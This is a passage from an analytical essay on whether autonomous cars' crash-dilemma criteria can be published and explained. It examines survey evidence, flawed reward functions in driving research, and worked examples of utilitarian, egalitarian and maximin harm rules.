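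Someone who counts only deaths will object to any net increase in them. A contractualist could instead compare what each person stands to lose and gain. Two extra deaths a year among 50 million people raise the average person's yearly risk of dying by 1 in 25 million, and in return everyone can examine the rule that might one day apply to them. Many people could reasonably accept that. A hundred extra deaths would raise the risk by 1 in 500,000, which gives them a stronger reason to refuse. Contractualists disagree, however, about whether to consider everyone's risk beforehand or the complaints of the people who die.

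The comparison with medicine has another weakness. A trial can show that aspirin works because everyone agrees that working means relieving pain. Tests could show that an opaque driving system predicts injuries accurately or reduces deaths, but not that it was right to hit a cyclist and spare the passenger, because people disagree about what would make that choice right. Testing may be enough when one manoeuvre is better for everyone, but when the manoeuvres differ mainly in who gets hurt, we also need a reason for the choice. Pedestrians also cannot refuse the risk in the way that patients can usually refuse a pill.

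### Criteria that people can exploit

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A program that minimises expected harm will hit the rider with the helmet, because she is less likely to suffer a serious brain injury. If it had to hit one of two other cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. In both cases, the people who took precautions would bear the harm. If the rule is public, it also gives riders a reason not to wear helmets.

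The rule would be just as unfair to careful riders if nobody knew about it, and secrecy would only prevent them from complaining. It can affect riders' behaviour only if they know about it, and the effect would be tiny if they judged the risks correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a helmet cuts a rider's yearly risk of dying in an ordinary crash from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000, but adds a 1 in 50 million risk of dying because a car is programmed to hit her rather than someone without a helmet. The helmet still lowers her overall risk by about 1 in 6,000, so she should keep it on. But people don't always respond to risks in proportion, and one widely reported crash might persuade some riders to take their helmets off.

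Vredenburgh has a reply to some kinds of gaming. A university ranking might use access to sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, which tempts universities to build gyms whether or not they help students. If people know what makes students better off, universities can work on that instead. The reply fails for helmets because a helmet reduces harm rather than just being a sign of lower harm, and the program selects the person wearing it for that reason.

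It would be better to change the rule. A manufacturer could program the car to ignore protective equipment and choose between the two riders at random. If a collision has a 20% chance of killing the rider with the helmet and a 50% chance of killing the other, minimising harm leads to 0.2 expected deaths and a coin toss leads to 0.35. Being fair to the careful rider therefore adds 0.15 expected deaths each time, which some people will find unacceptable. The public can debate this trade-off only if it knows the rule.

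Someone might also exploit a published rule. If cars always swerved to save the larger group, three people could step into a mountain road to send a passenger over the edge. But they could die if the car's sensors or steering failed, and there are easier ways to commit murder. Pranksters who only want to stop a car can rely on its ordinary braking, so they don't need to know its rule for dilemmas.

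*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* discusses other objections to full transparency, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public and the loss of a company's competitive edge. These objections are weaker against publishing a crash criterion, because the criterion contains no personal data and, if every manufacturer has to publish one, none gives away more than its rivals.

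### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

Publicity might also put people off buying autonomous vehicles. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, with samples totalling 1,928 people. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scenario, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong, typically about 10% of the sample.

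| Survey | Sample | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether to sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, imagining a family member on board | Median likelihood 50 out of 100 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimises casualties |
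| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points to give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without government regulation that enforces sacrifice | Median likelihood 59 without regulation, 21 with it |

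The participants approved of cars that minimise casualties and wanted other people to have them, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's sacrifices without making any. Governments often solve such problems by regulation. But here regulation might delay the adoption of autonomous vehicles and cause more deaths than the casualty-minimising algorithm prevents. To take another invented example, suppose autonomous vehicles saved 10,000 lives a year and a casualty-minimising rule saved 50 more. A month's delay would then lead to about 830 deaths, and the rule would take almost 17 years to save that many people.

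The survey participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, do not necessarily represent the US population, and they were imagining a purchase that none of them could make at the time. The scenarios also left out uncertainty about who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves caution that attitudes at the start of a public debate may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) likewise warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys that may not reflect the real situation. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) objects that participants had too little information about the casualty-minimising option, and recommends fully describing its consequences for both passengers and pedestrians. If a fuller description would change people's answers, that is a reason to explain the criteria better.

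Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, studied the choices people made in a virtual car rather than their opinions. Participants generally spared as many people as they could, and one condition involved sacrificing themselves. These results fit the approval that Bonnefon and colleagues found, but they don't show which cars people would buy.

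None of this counts directly against making the rules public. Participants in the surveys of Bonnefon and colleagues knew the rule of each car they judged, so the surveys didn't compare disclosed rules with secret ones. The results suggest that many people won't buy a car that may sacrifice them, which is a problem for rules that allow the sacrifice. A manufacturer could publish a rule that protects passengers and, on these figures, find more buyers.

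A critic could still argue that if minimising casualties is the best rule, and people buy cars that follow it only when they don't know about it, secrecy would save lives. But the manufacturer would be hiding from its customers that their own car might kill them, so they would not have agreed to the risk. The secret might also come out in the first crash investigation, and buyers could lose trust in autonomous vehicles altogether.

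Cars with a less extreme rule might sell better. Only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, so a car could protect its passenger when equal numbers of lives are at stake and still match what most participants thought right. Evans and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could count whether someone is its passenger as one relevant factor alongside everyone's welfare. The surveys did not test whether people would buy such a car. Sales also cannot settle whether its rule is acceptable, because pedestrians bear some of the risk but are not the ones buying the car. Pedestrians could complain to regulators about the rule, but only if they knew what it was.

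## Choosing by reward, and why it does not settle a dilemma

Many driving programs choose the manoeuvre with the highest expected total reward. This criterion seems explainable, since a manufacturer could publish the reward function, the formula that produces the scores, and show how each manoeuvre scored. But engineers write reward functions mainly for ordinary driving, and a function that works well there can lead to an arbitrary choice when every manoeuvre ends in a collision.

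### A reward for ordinary driving

The simulated car of de Moura and colleagues has a reward with two parts, performance and consequences:

reward = performance + consequences

performance = w₁ × distance from the path + w₂ × heading error + w₃ × arrival time

The distance is how far the car is sideways from its planned path, and the heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the path. Each w is a weight that determines how much its quantity counts. A stationary car receives a fixed penalty instead.

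The consequences are also a sum, made up of a traffic term and a proximity term. The traffic term subtracts points for speeding, driving in the opposite lane or driving on the pavement. The proximity term subtracts a fixed amount when the program predicts that someone will be inside the safety zone around the car. This amount is then adjusted for whether the car and the other road user are approaching each other faster or more slowly than before. Proximity penalties are about ten times as large as traffic penalties, so that the car does not risk a collision just to obey a traffic rule.

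The program turns these scores into a policy by *value iteration*. It gives every state a provisional value, such as zero, and improves the values in rounds with the formula for V(s), known as the Bellman equation. Suppose that every action in state C causes a collision with a penalty of 100 points, that state B leads only to C, and that state A leads either to B or to a clear road. After the first round, C is worth −100. After the second, B is worth −90, because the discount factor γ is 0.9. A stays at 0, because the formula uses the highest-valued action, which leads to the clear road. Each round passes the collision penalty back one more step, until it reaches a state where some action avoids the collision.

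This works only if the program looks far enough ahead to detect the collision. In one simulation by de Moura and colleagues, the car planned four steps ahead. It didn't detect the penalty for a coming collision, so it stayed off the pavement to avoid the smaller penalty for driving there, and crashed. When it planned five steps ahead, it accelerated, drove onto the pavement and avoided the crash.

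De Moura and colleagues set the weights "heuristically". They adjusted those for the performance term until the car reached its goal along the path when other road users were ignored. They admit the resulting behaviour was not ideal, since the car made a small, legal but pointless change of direction. Choosing weights that produce sensible driving on an empty road does not establish how much arrival time should matter in a crash.

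### When every option ends in a collision

According to Evans and colleagues, this model gave every collision the same fixed cost, regardless of whom the car hit. That matters little in ordinary driving, where the car avoids all collisions. In a dilemma, every manoeuvre leads to a collision, so the fixed cost cancels out and the choice depends on the remaining terms.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the car cannot stop in time. It can hold its speed, brake, or swerve into a roadside barrier, which would only bruise the passenger. Invented scores for these three options might be as follows.

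| Manoeuvre | Collision | Distance from path | Heading | Arrival time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed, hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h | −100 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −101 |
| Brake, hit the pedestrian at 20 km/h | −100 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −103 |
| Swerve into the barrier | −100 | −4 | −2 | −3 | −109 |

The car hits the pedestrian at full speed, because braking would make it late and swerving would take it off its path. The totals rank the most harmful manoeuvre first and the least harmful last. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 would not change the ranking, because it would take another 900 points from every row. Adding a term for smooth driving would make things worse by penalising braking and swerving.

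The example leaves out the part of the proximity term that depends on closing speed. With a large enough weight, that part could change the choice to braking. But it is the same for a pedestrian as for a lorry, so it wouldn't reliably favour the less harmful collision.

The table follows the 2020 version of the reward, in which a car that collides still gets its performance score. Evans and colleagues later wrote the function so that a collision receives only the fixed penalty. All three manoeuvres would then score −100, and the choice between them would depend on the steps before the crash. Because later penalties count for less, a collision one step later lowers the score by only 90 points, and the car may earn something for progress in the meantime. It might therefore hit a pedestrian a moment later instead of scraping a barrier now.

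When every action leads to a collision, De Moura and colleagues' program stops using the reward and applies one of three ethical rules based on expected harm. They warn that criteria designed for ordinary driving could give morally unjustifiable results in such cases, and Evans and colleagues agree that performance criteria make no sense there. A car that kept using the reward would still choose an action, but its designers might never have considered which leftover term in the reward would determine the choice.

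### Where the opacity comes from

If the manufacturer in the example published its reward formula, the pedestrian's family could check the arithmetic and learn that the car held its speed to save two points of arrival time. That would be a faithful explanation, but few people reading the formula before the crash would have realised that punctuality could decide who gets hurt. The formula does not describe harm, so the public cannot use it to discuss how the car distributes harm. To fix this, engineers have to add a measure of harm to the formula.

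A reward formula can include harm and still have weights that nobody can justify. Suppose it subtracts 50 points for a broken leg and one point for each second of delay. Anyone can read these numbers, but if the company chose 50 because the car then drove well in tests, it can't answer someone who thinks the figure should be 500. To do that, it would have to explain why a broken leg should count as much as 50 seconds of delay.

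Even a well-justified formula may not explain what the car does if the policy is learned. The program of de Moura and colleagues calculates its policy from the reward, so engineers can recover the total for each manoeuvre. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually adjusts its policy, often a neural network, towards those that bring higher rewards. The network only approximates the best policy. If the car hits a cyclist, that manoeuvre may have had the highest total under the formula, or the network may have learned badly. Nobody can tell which from the formula alone, and improving the formula doesn't make the network readable.

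### Rewards in driving research

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and the other details of the learning problem, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

A study of the reward functions in ten publications compared two trips. In one, the car stays parked, and in the other it drives well until it crashes halfway. Anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Nine of the publications gave enough information to calculate the totals, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine reward functions. This can happen when a car earns points for progress. If half the journey earns 200 points and a crash loses 100, crashing halfway scores 100 more than staying parked.

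Another test of a reward is how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 40 and a parked car gets 0. Four successful trips then balance one crash, so a car that crashes on every fifth trip scores as well as one that never moves. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision for nine rewards and compared them with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where leniency about crashes is easier to excuse.

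Low collision penalties have a technical reason. A car that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty may teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

The weights had little justification either. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. Weights chosen this way may suit only the tested situations, which are unlikely to include a dilemma. These were research projects, so the review doesn't show what manufacturers use in cars on the road.

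Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same faults. The simplest safety term was still a fixed penalty, which penalizes a gentle bump as much as hitting pedestrians at high speed. They repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car loses points for every second it waits. If it loses one point a second for waiting and 50 for a collision, it scores higher by crashing than by waiting a minute. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the weights. They also consider the tests of Knox and colleagues impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving, and call for an automatic method.

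Some of the reviewed rewards were better. One used a penalty of x × (speed² + 0.5), so a crash at 20 metres per second is penalised about four times as heavily as one at 10. Others set different penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects.

Progress since then has been uneven. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes the typical reward as a weighted sum, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms. In *CRAFT* (2026), the penalty for a simulated collision grows with impact speed, but only the first collision counts. A car that scraped a barrier and then hit a cyclist would be penalised only for hitting the barrier. A second reward in the same system sets the penalty at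 5 for a collision and 2 for running a red light, a ratio that is hard to justify if the collision injures someone.

### Learning a reward from people's judgements

If engineers can't justify the weights, they could try to learn them from other people. One method infers a reward from recordings of expert drivers. Another infers it from which of two drives people say they prefer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward function written by an engineer and uses people's preferences to correct it only where it scores bad steps too highly.

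Knox and colleagues see a basic difficulty with learned rewards, because nobody can check whether one is right without already knowing the right reward. They think trusting a learned reward blindly is especially unacceptable for driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds that rewards learned from expert data need a lot of good data and lack explainability.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, trained on people's preferences, that takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and either holds course, swerves left or swerves right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, trained the program on 160 and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each direction. A codebook gives the correct answer under each of two moral theories.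 The "utilitarian" answer is the manoeuvre that hits the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer is always to hold course.

Two people from a college population, neither with any training in these theories, looked at pairs of simulated drives and chose the more ethical one in each pair. From their choices, the researchers trained a reward model, a program that gives each action in each situation a score. Adding up the scores along a drive gives its total, R, and the model predicts people's preferences from the difference between two totals:

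probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

For example, if drive A scores 2 and drive B scores 1, the predicted probability of preferring A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The researchers then trained the driving policy for two million steps on a combined reward, weighting the learned scores at 0.7 and a basic safety reward at 0.3.

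The resulting policy agreed with the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the policy directly on a hand-written reward, agreement peaked at 90.3%. The figures may not be strictly comparable. No whole number of scenarios out of 40 gives 90.3%, so the peak probably comes from a different measurement made during training. Still, the gap is large, and Mbrice and colleagues attribute it to the raters. They report that in about half the scenarios the car sacrificed itself when it should have minimised casualties, and think this happened because the raters rewarded apparent heroism.

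There are reasons to doubt this explanation. A liking for heroism would not explain why the policy only held course or swerved right, when swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. The utilitarian answers also count only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger to spare them would usually be correct.

Mbrice and colleagues also suggest omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. That might explain holding course but not swerving right. They give another explanation in a graph caption, that the reward model had overfitted to noise, meaning it had learned accidental features of the raters' choices. Always swerving left would have been correct in half of the scenarios, which suggests that the training failed in a rather basic way.

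The study had only two raters, so it cannot show what people in general prefer, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. They also kept no statistics on how consistently their graders applied the codebook. The policy learned the Kantian answer, but that answer was the same in every scenario, so a program that ignored the scenario would have done equally well. The researchers treat this part of the study only as a check that their software worked.

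The study is better evidence about explainability than about what people value. The researchers had the scenarios, the correct answers and the reward model, yet their explanations of the car's behaviour are inconsistent with one another. A victim's family would have much less information. They could learn that the car took the manoeuvre with the highest score and that the scores came from two people's choices, but not which feature of the situation had mattered.

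### What can be said for optimisation

Evans and colleagues are more optimistic about learning part of a reward. They would let a machine-learning program estimate the weights and thresholds from driving data, and they believe the system stays explainable because people define the reward function in advance. They would fit the ethical weights to selected dilemma situations first, so that later adjustments for ordinary driving don't undo them.

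This is partly right. With predefined terms, engineers can say how many points a manoeuvre lost for closing speed and how many for arriving late, which nobody could do with the learned scores of Mbrice and colleagues. But if the program sets the weight for arrival time at 7.3, the company can defend that number only by saying that it fits the data. This may be good enough for keeping to a lane, since recordings contain many examples of drivers doing it well. But dilemmas are rare in the recordings, and what drivers did in them by reflex is a poor guide to what a car should do. In a dilemma, the program of Evans and colleagues chooses by expected harm instead of this reward.

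A stated ethical rule can also be a form of optimisation. If the rule is to take the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm, a program adds up the expected harm of each manoeuvre and picks the one with the smallest total. Maximising a reward equal to minus that total would produce the same choice. So the fact that a car maximises or minimises something is not in itself a reason to object to its criterion.

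Adding harm to an ordinary driving reward solves only part of the problem. Suppose the earlier example replaces the fixed penalty of 100 with expected harm: 60 points for hitting the pedestrian at full speed, 20 for hitting her after braking and 2 for hitting the barrier. The totals become −61, −23 and −11, and the car now swerves into the barrier. But if there were no barrier and braking reduced the expected harm only from 60 to 59, braking would remove one point of harm and add a two-point penalty for arriving later. The car would therefore hold its speed, saving the passenger a little time while slightly increasing the expected harm to the pedestrian.

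Some people might accept such trades if the exchange rate were public and well justified. Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money, using figures such as the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. Governments already use such values to weigh costs against small risks of death. These weights are better justified than most, but in a dilemma they can still let property outweigh a person's safety, which can be hard to accept. A 2% chance of killing a cyclist would count as $232,000, so a car that had to hit either the cyclist or an empty sports car worth $300,000 would hit the cyclist.

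Another option is to limit harm separately from the reward. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a car to maximise a driving reward while keeping the expected value of a measure of risk to road users below a set threshold. They calculate each risk as the probability of a collision times the severity of the harm, which depends on the masses and speeds of the vehicles or people involved and the angle of the collision. The measure combines the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst possible harm. They report that the car exposes people to less risk than the systems they compared it with.

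Without the limit on risk, their driving reward would be alarming. It gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. A parked car scores zero, so by the break-even test of Knox and colleagues, driving would be worthwhile even if the car hit a pedestrian on six trips out of ten and arrived on the other four. The limit therefore has to provide most of the protection. But it applies to the expected cost over a whole trip. Once a car is below the limit, the limit gives it no incentive to reduce harm further, so it doesn't ensure that the car picks the less harmful manoeuvre in a particular dilemma.

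A stricter method compares manoeuvres by harm first and uses convenience only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that no single-number reward can represent a preference that ranks any chance of an unsafe outcome below every safe outcome.

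Single-number rewards require what *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes as a break-even point between better and worse outcomes. If a death subtracts a million points and a minute's delay subtracts one, a one-in-a-million chance of death is exactly as bad as the delay. A larger penalty moves the break-even point but doesn't remove it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a reward function can encode only goals that share a common scale. In practice, a very large weight on harm could imitate a strict priority on avoiding harm, as long as differences in harm never became too small.

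A car that gave safety strict priority in ordinary driving would never drive at all, because every trip carries some risk. This objection doesn't apply in a dilemma, where no safe option remains, so a strict priority is much easier to defend there. But if two manoeuvres had expected harms of 20.0 and 20.1, the car would choose between them on a difference that its sensors can't reliably measure. Designers could treat harms within a certain margin as equal, but they would have to choose the margin, and Abouelazm and colleagues point out that such thresholds need manual tuning.

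A manufacturer can therefore use optimisation and still have an explainable criterion for dilemmas. The quantity it optimises has to describe harm to people, and the manufacturer has to publish that quantity and justify any weights in it. The criterion should also not let greater comfort or savings in time or repair costs offset a more serious injury. An ordinary weighted sum allows this even when harm is one of its terms.

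## Choosing by a stated ethical rule

The program that de Moura and colleagues built uses a single condition to switch from reward to an ethical rule. If some action avoids a collision, the car discards the actions that collide and takes the remaining action with the highest value. If every action collides, the program sets the reward function aside and ranks the actions by the harm each would do to each road user. The researchers tried three ways of ranking them and did not recommend any.

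### Measuring harm

The harm to a road user depends on how much the collision changes that person's velocity:

harm = vulnerability × |velocity after − velocity before|

Vulnerability is a constant for each type of road user that should reflect how likely a given change of velocity is to injure them, so a pedestrian would normally have a higher value than someone in a car. Velocity includes direction, so a crash that pushes a vehicle backwards changes its velocity more than one that stops it.

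The program calculates the velocity after a crash between two vehicles by treating them as points that stick together and keep their total momentum. In the simulation, the autonomous car weighs 2,185 kg with its occupant and the oncoming car weighs 1,145 kg. If they meet head-on at 4 and 10 metres per second respectively, they then move together at (2,185 × 4 − 1,145 × 10) / 3,330 = −0.8 metres per second, so the lighter car pushes the heavier one back slightly. The heavier car's velocity changes by 4.8 metres per second and the lighter car's by 9.2. In any crash between these two cars, the lighter one's velocity changes 1.9 times as much because the heavier one has 1.9 times the mass.

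When a car hits a pedestrian, the program assumes that she takes on the car's velocity and the car does not slow down, so the harm to the car's passenger is zero. If a pedestrian is crossing at 1 metre per second and a car hits her from the side at 4 metres per second, her velocity changes by √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1 metres per second.

The program then averages the harm over the possible results of an action, as it does with rewards, to get the *expected harm* to each person.

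### Three rules

Write H₁(a), H₂(a) and so on for the expected harm that action a does to each road user. The utilitarian rule takes the action with the smallest total:

minimise Σ Hₖ(a)

The contractarian rule comes from Rawls, who allowed inequalities only if they benefit the people who are worst off. It has two steps. The car first finds the action a* that spreads harm most evenly, which is the one with the smallest standard deviation σ:

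a* = the action that minimises σ(H₁(a), …, Hₙ(a))

It then looks for an action that lowers the largest expected harm without raising anyone else's:

minimise the largest Hᵢ(a), subject to Hⱼ(a) ≤ Hⱼ(a*) for everyone else

The egalitarian rule combines the two concerns in one score, the variance-weighted sum mentioned earlier:

minimise Σ varₖ(a) × Hₖ(a)

Variance normally describes a whole group, so the variance of one person's harm has no obvious meaning. The scores that de Moura and colleagues print match the squared difference between that person's harm and the average harm, (Hₖ − mean)², so the program presumably calculates this.

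All three rules are short enough to publish and can be stated in ordinary words: do the least harm overall, share the harm as evenly as possible, or do something in between.

### Two pedestrians and an oncoming car

De Moura and colleagues ran their hand-built dilemma, which involves two pedestrians and an oncoming car, three times from the same state, once with each rule. For each run, they list the expected harms of five or six of the fifteen actions. The table below shows the action the car chose in each run and one it rejected in the egalitarian run. All four actions steer hard in the same direction.

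| Run and action | Autonomous car | Pedestrian 1 | Oncoming car | Pedestrian 2 | Total | Spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: slow down | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 | 4.96 | 1.56 |
| Contractarian: hold speed | 0.383 | 4.38 | 0.730 | 4.00 | 9.49 | 1.83 |
| Egalitarian: speed up | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 10.77 | 2.07 |
| Egalitarian, rejected: hold speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 5.81 | 1.89 |

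Under the utilitarian rule, the car slowed down and steered away from the oncoming car, which put the first pedestrian in its path. The next best action had a total of 9.96, about twice that of the chosen action, because the car would probably have hit the oncoming car.

In the contractarian run, the car instead held its speed. This had a spread of only 1.83, since it did roughly equal harm to the two pedestrians and very little to anyone in the cars. Every listed action that slowed the car led to a crash with the oncoming car and spared both pedestrians, with a spread between 2.81 and 2.89. The second step of the rule did not change the result, because the rule forbids making anyone else worse off. Slowing down would have reduced the pedestrians' harm to zero but raised the harm to the car's own occupant from about 0.4 to about 3.5.

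The egalitarian run produced the choice mentioned earlier, speeding up towards both pedestrians instead of holding speed and hitting one.

These were predictions at the moment of choice, and the car recalculated its policy before the collision. It hit a pedestrian in all three runs, at 3.1 metres per second under the utilitarian rule, 4 under the contractarian rule and 4.5 under the egalitarian rule.

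The three programs chose from different lists of harms, so their runs do not directly compare the three moral theories. When applied to the harms from the egalitarian run, the utilitarian and contractarian rules both select holding speed, which has the lowest total harm and the smallest spread of the five listed actions, while the egalitarian rule selects speeding up. This is the only disagreement in the published figures, since all three rules select the same action on each of the other two lists.

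### What went wrong with the egalitarian rule

Anyone with a calculator can work out why the car sped up. If it holds its speed, the four expected harms are 0.385, 4.69, 0.735 and 0, which average 1.45. The first pedestrian's harm of 4.69 is 3.24 above the average. Multiplying her harm by the square of that difference, about 10.5, gives her share of the score, about 49.2. The two cars add about 0.4 each, and the second pedestrian adds nothing because her expected harm is 0. The total is 49.98, which matches the published score of 50.00 apart from rounding.

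If the car speeds up, the average harm rises to 2.69, mainly because the second pedestrian is also hurt. The first pedestrian's harm is slightly greater than before, but it is closer to the average, so her multiplier drops to 4.9 and her share of the score to 24.2. The second pedestrian's injury adds 16.8. The two cars bring the total to 46.0, close to the published 46.05. Hitting a second person improves the score because it makes the first person's injury less unusual.

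Speeding up also exposes every road user (the car's occupant, the people in the oncoming car and both pedestrians) to more expected harm than holding speed would. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. If equality matters in itself, there is some reason to make some people worse off even when nobody gains.

De Moura and colleagues saw that the rule had produced the worst consequences of the three and suggested trying a measure other than variance. Evans and colleagues later proposed using the distance from the average instead of its square. On the same harms, holding speed then scores 16.1 and speeding up scores 22.2, so the car would hit one pedestrian instead of two. Another fix would be to multiply the total harm by the ordinary variance of the whole group, which gives scores of 20.7 and 46.2, respectively.

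Under both repairs, a crash that injures everyone equally still scores zero, however bad the injuries are. A car following either rule would therefore do 10 units of harm to each of four people rather than 10.1 units to one of them and none to the rest. Designers could fix this by counting total harm separately, but they would then have to decide how much extra harm a more equal distribution is worth.

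The egalitarian rule was bad, though it sounded reasonable when its designers described it in words. They published the formula and the harms, so a reader can find the fault, trace it to one term and test a replacement without building another car. By contrast, Mbrice and colleagues could only guess what had gone wrong with their learned scores.

### The same action with different harms

The predicted harms of slowing down while steering hard differ across the three runs, even though the car starts from the same state each time. This difference is harder to explain than the other results.

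| Run | Autonomous car | Pedestrian 1 | Oncoming car | Pedestrian 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 3.64 | 0 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 3.77 | 3.34 | 7.20 | 0 |

The likely reason is that projecting later collisions back to an earlier state, as described above, also carries back their harms. Those harms depend on what the car would do next, which depends on the rule it follows. The harm of slowing down now therefore includes the harm of the car's next choice.

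This is an inference, because de Moura and colleagues do not print the later steps, but the utilitarian figures support it. They match a 0.9 chance that the car reaches a position from which it hits the first pedestrian, with a harm of 4.33, and a 0.1 chance that it reaches one from which it hits the oncoming car, with harms of 3.64 and 6.94. The neighbouring action, with gentler steering, fits the same harms with the chances reversed. Its figures are 3.28 (0.9 × 3.64), 0.433 (0.1 × 4.33) and 6.25 (0.9 × 6.94).

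The contractarian figures fit less well. If the same later collisions were available in that run, the contractarian rule should also have favoured hitting the pedestrian, since a single harm of 4.33 has a spread of 1.87, lower than the 2.89 for the crash between the cars. Either the later options or something else changed between the runs.

Suppose the second pedestrian's family asked why the car in the contractarian run did not slow down. The company could answer that slowing down would have distributed the harm less evenly. But if the family then asked why slowing down would have led to a crash with the oncoming car, when it did not in the utilitarian run, nobody could answer without a record of the later steps.

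### How far to trust the numbers

The simulated speeds were too low for the researchers to find a difference in vulnerability in the fatality statistics they had, so they set the vulnerability constant to 1 for everybody. This treats a pedestrian as no more fragile than a belted car occupant. The utilitarian run chose to hit the first pedestrian because of this assumption. If we multiply the pedestrians' harm by 2.4 or more and leave the other figures in that run unchanged, hitting the oncoming car has the lower total harm. The later choices might also change, so 2.4 is only a rough figure, but the same utilitarian rule could protect either the pedestrian or the people in the cars, depending on a constant that the designers had no data to set.

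The simulation treated road users as points, so it left out the angle of impact, the parts of a car that absorb energy, and what happens to a pedestrian after she hits the bonnet. It also assumed perfect knowledge of everyone's position. Computing each policy took 60 to 802 seconds, but a real car would have to do it in about a second.

These faults come from the inputs, not the rules themselves. Designers could improve the inputs with a faster computer, better injury data and better sensors, and keep the rule as it is. But a company that publishes the rule "the car minimises total expected harm" also has to publish the vulnerability constants, because they can determine who gets hit.

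### Protecting whoever is worst off

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a simpler procedure in 2017, also based on Rawls's ideas. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called *maximin* because it maximises the minimum.

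Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains the procedure with a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. Anyone the car does not endanger has a 0.99 probability of survival. If the car brakes, each pedestrian's probability is 0.05, and if it swerves, the passenger's is 0.01. The program has three steps.

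1. Find the lowest probability of survival under each action. Here it is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving.
2. Take the action for which this lowest figure is highest. The car brakes.
3. If two actions tie, remove the tied figures and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates the actions in the end, choose at random.

Leben added the third step himself, including the random choice.

The car therefore hits four people to protect one. Compared with swerving, braking raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5%, but it also raises the expected number of deaths from 1.03 to 3.81. If the pedestrians had the 1% chance and the passenger the 5% chance, the car would swerve. The choice would depend on noise in the data unless accident records could reliably distinguish a 1% chance of survival from a 5% chance for the particular crash the car is about to have.

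Leben has two replies to the complaint that this is counterintuitive. The first is that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second is that people who did not know which of the five they would be might prefer maximin. The first reply is fair, though we would still have to decide which counterintuitive results to accept. The second is doubtful. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves. If she cares only about surviving, she should want it to swerve. The economist John Harsanyi used the same kind of reasoning against Rawls's principle in general.

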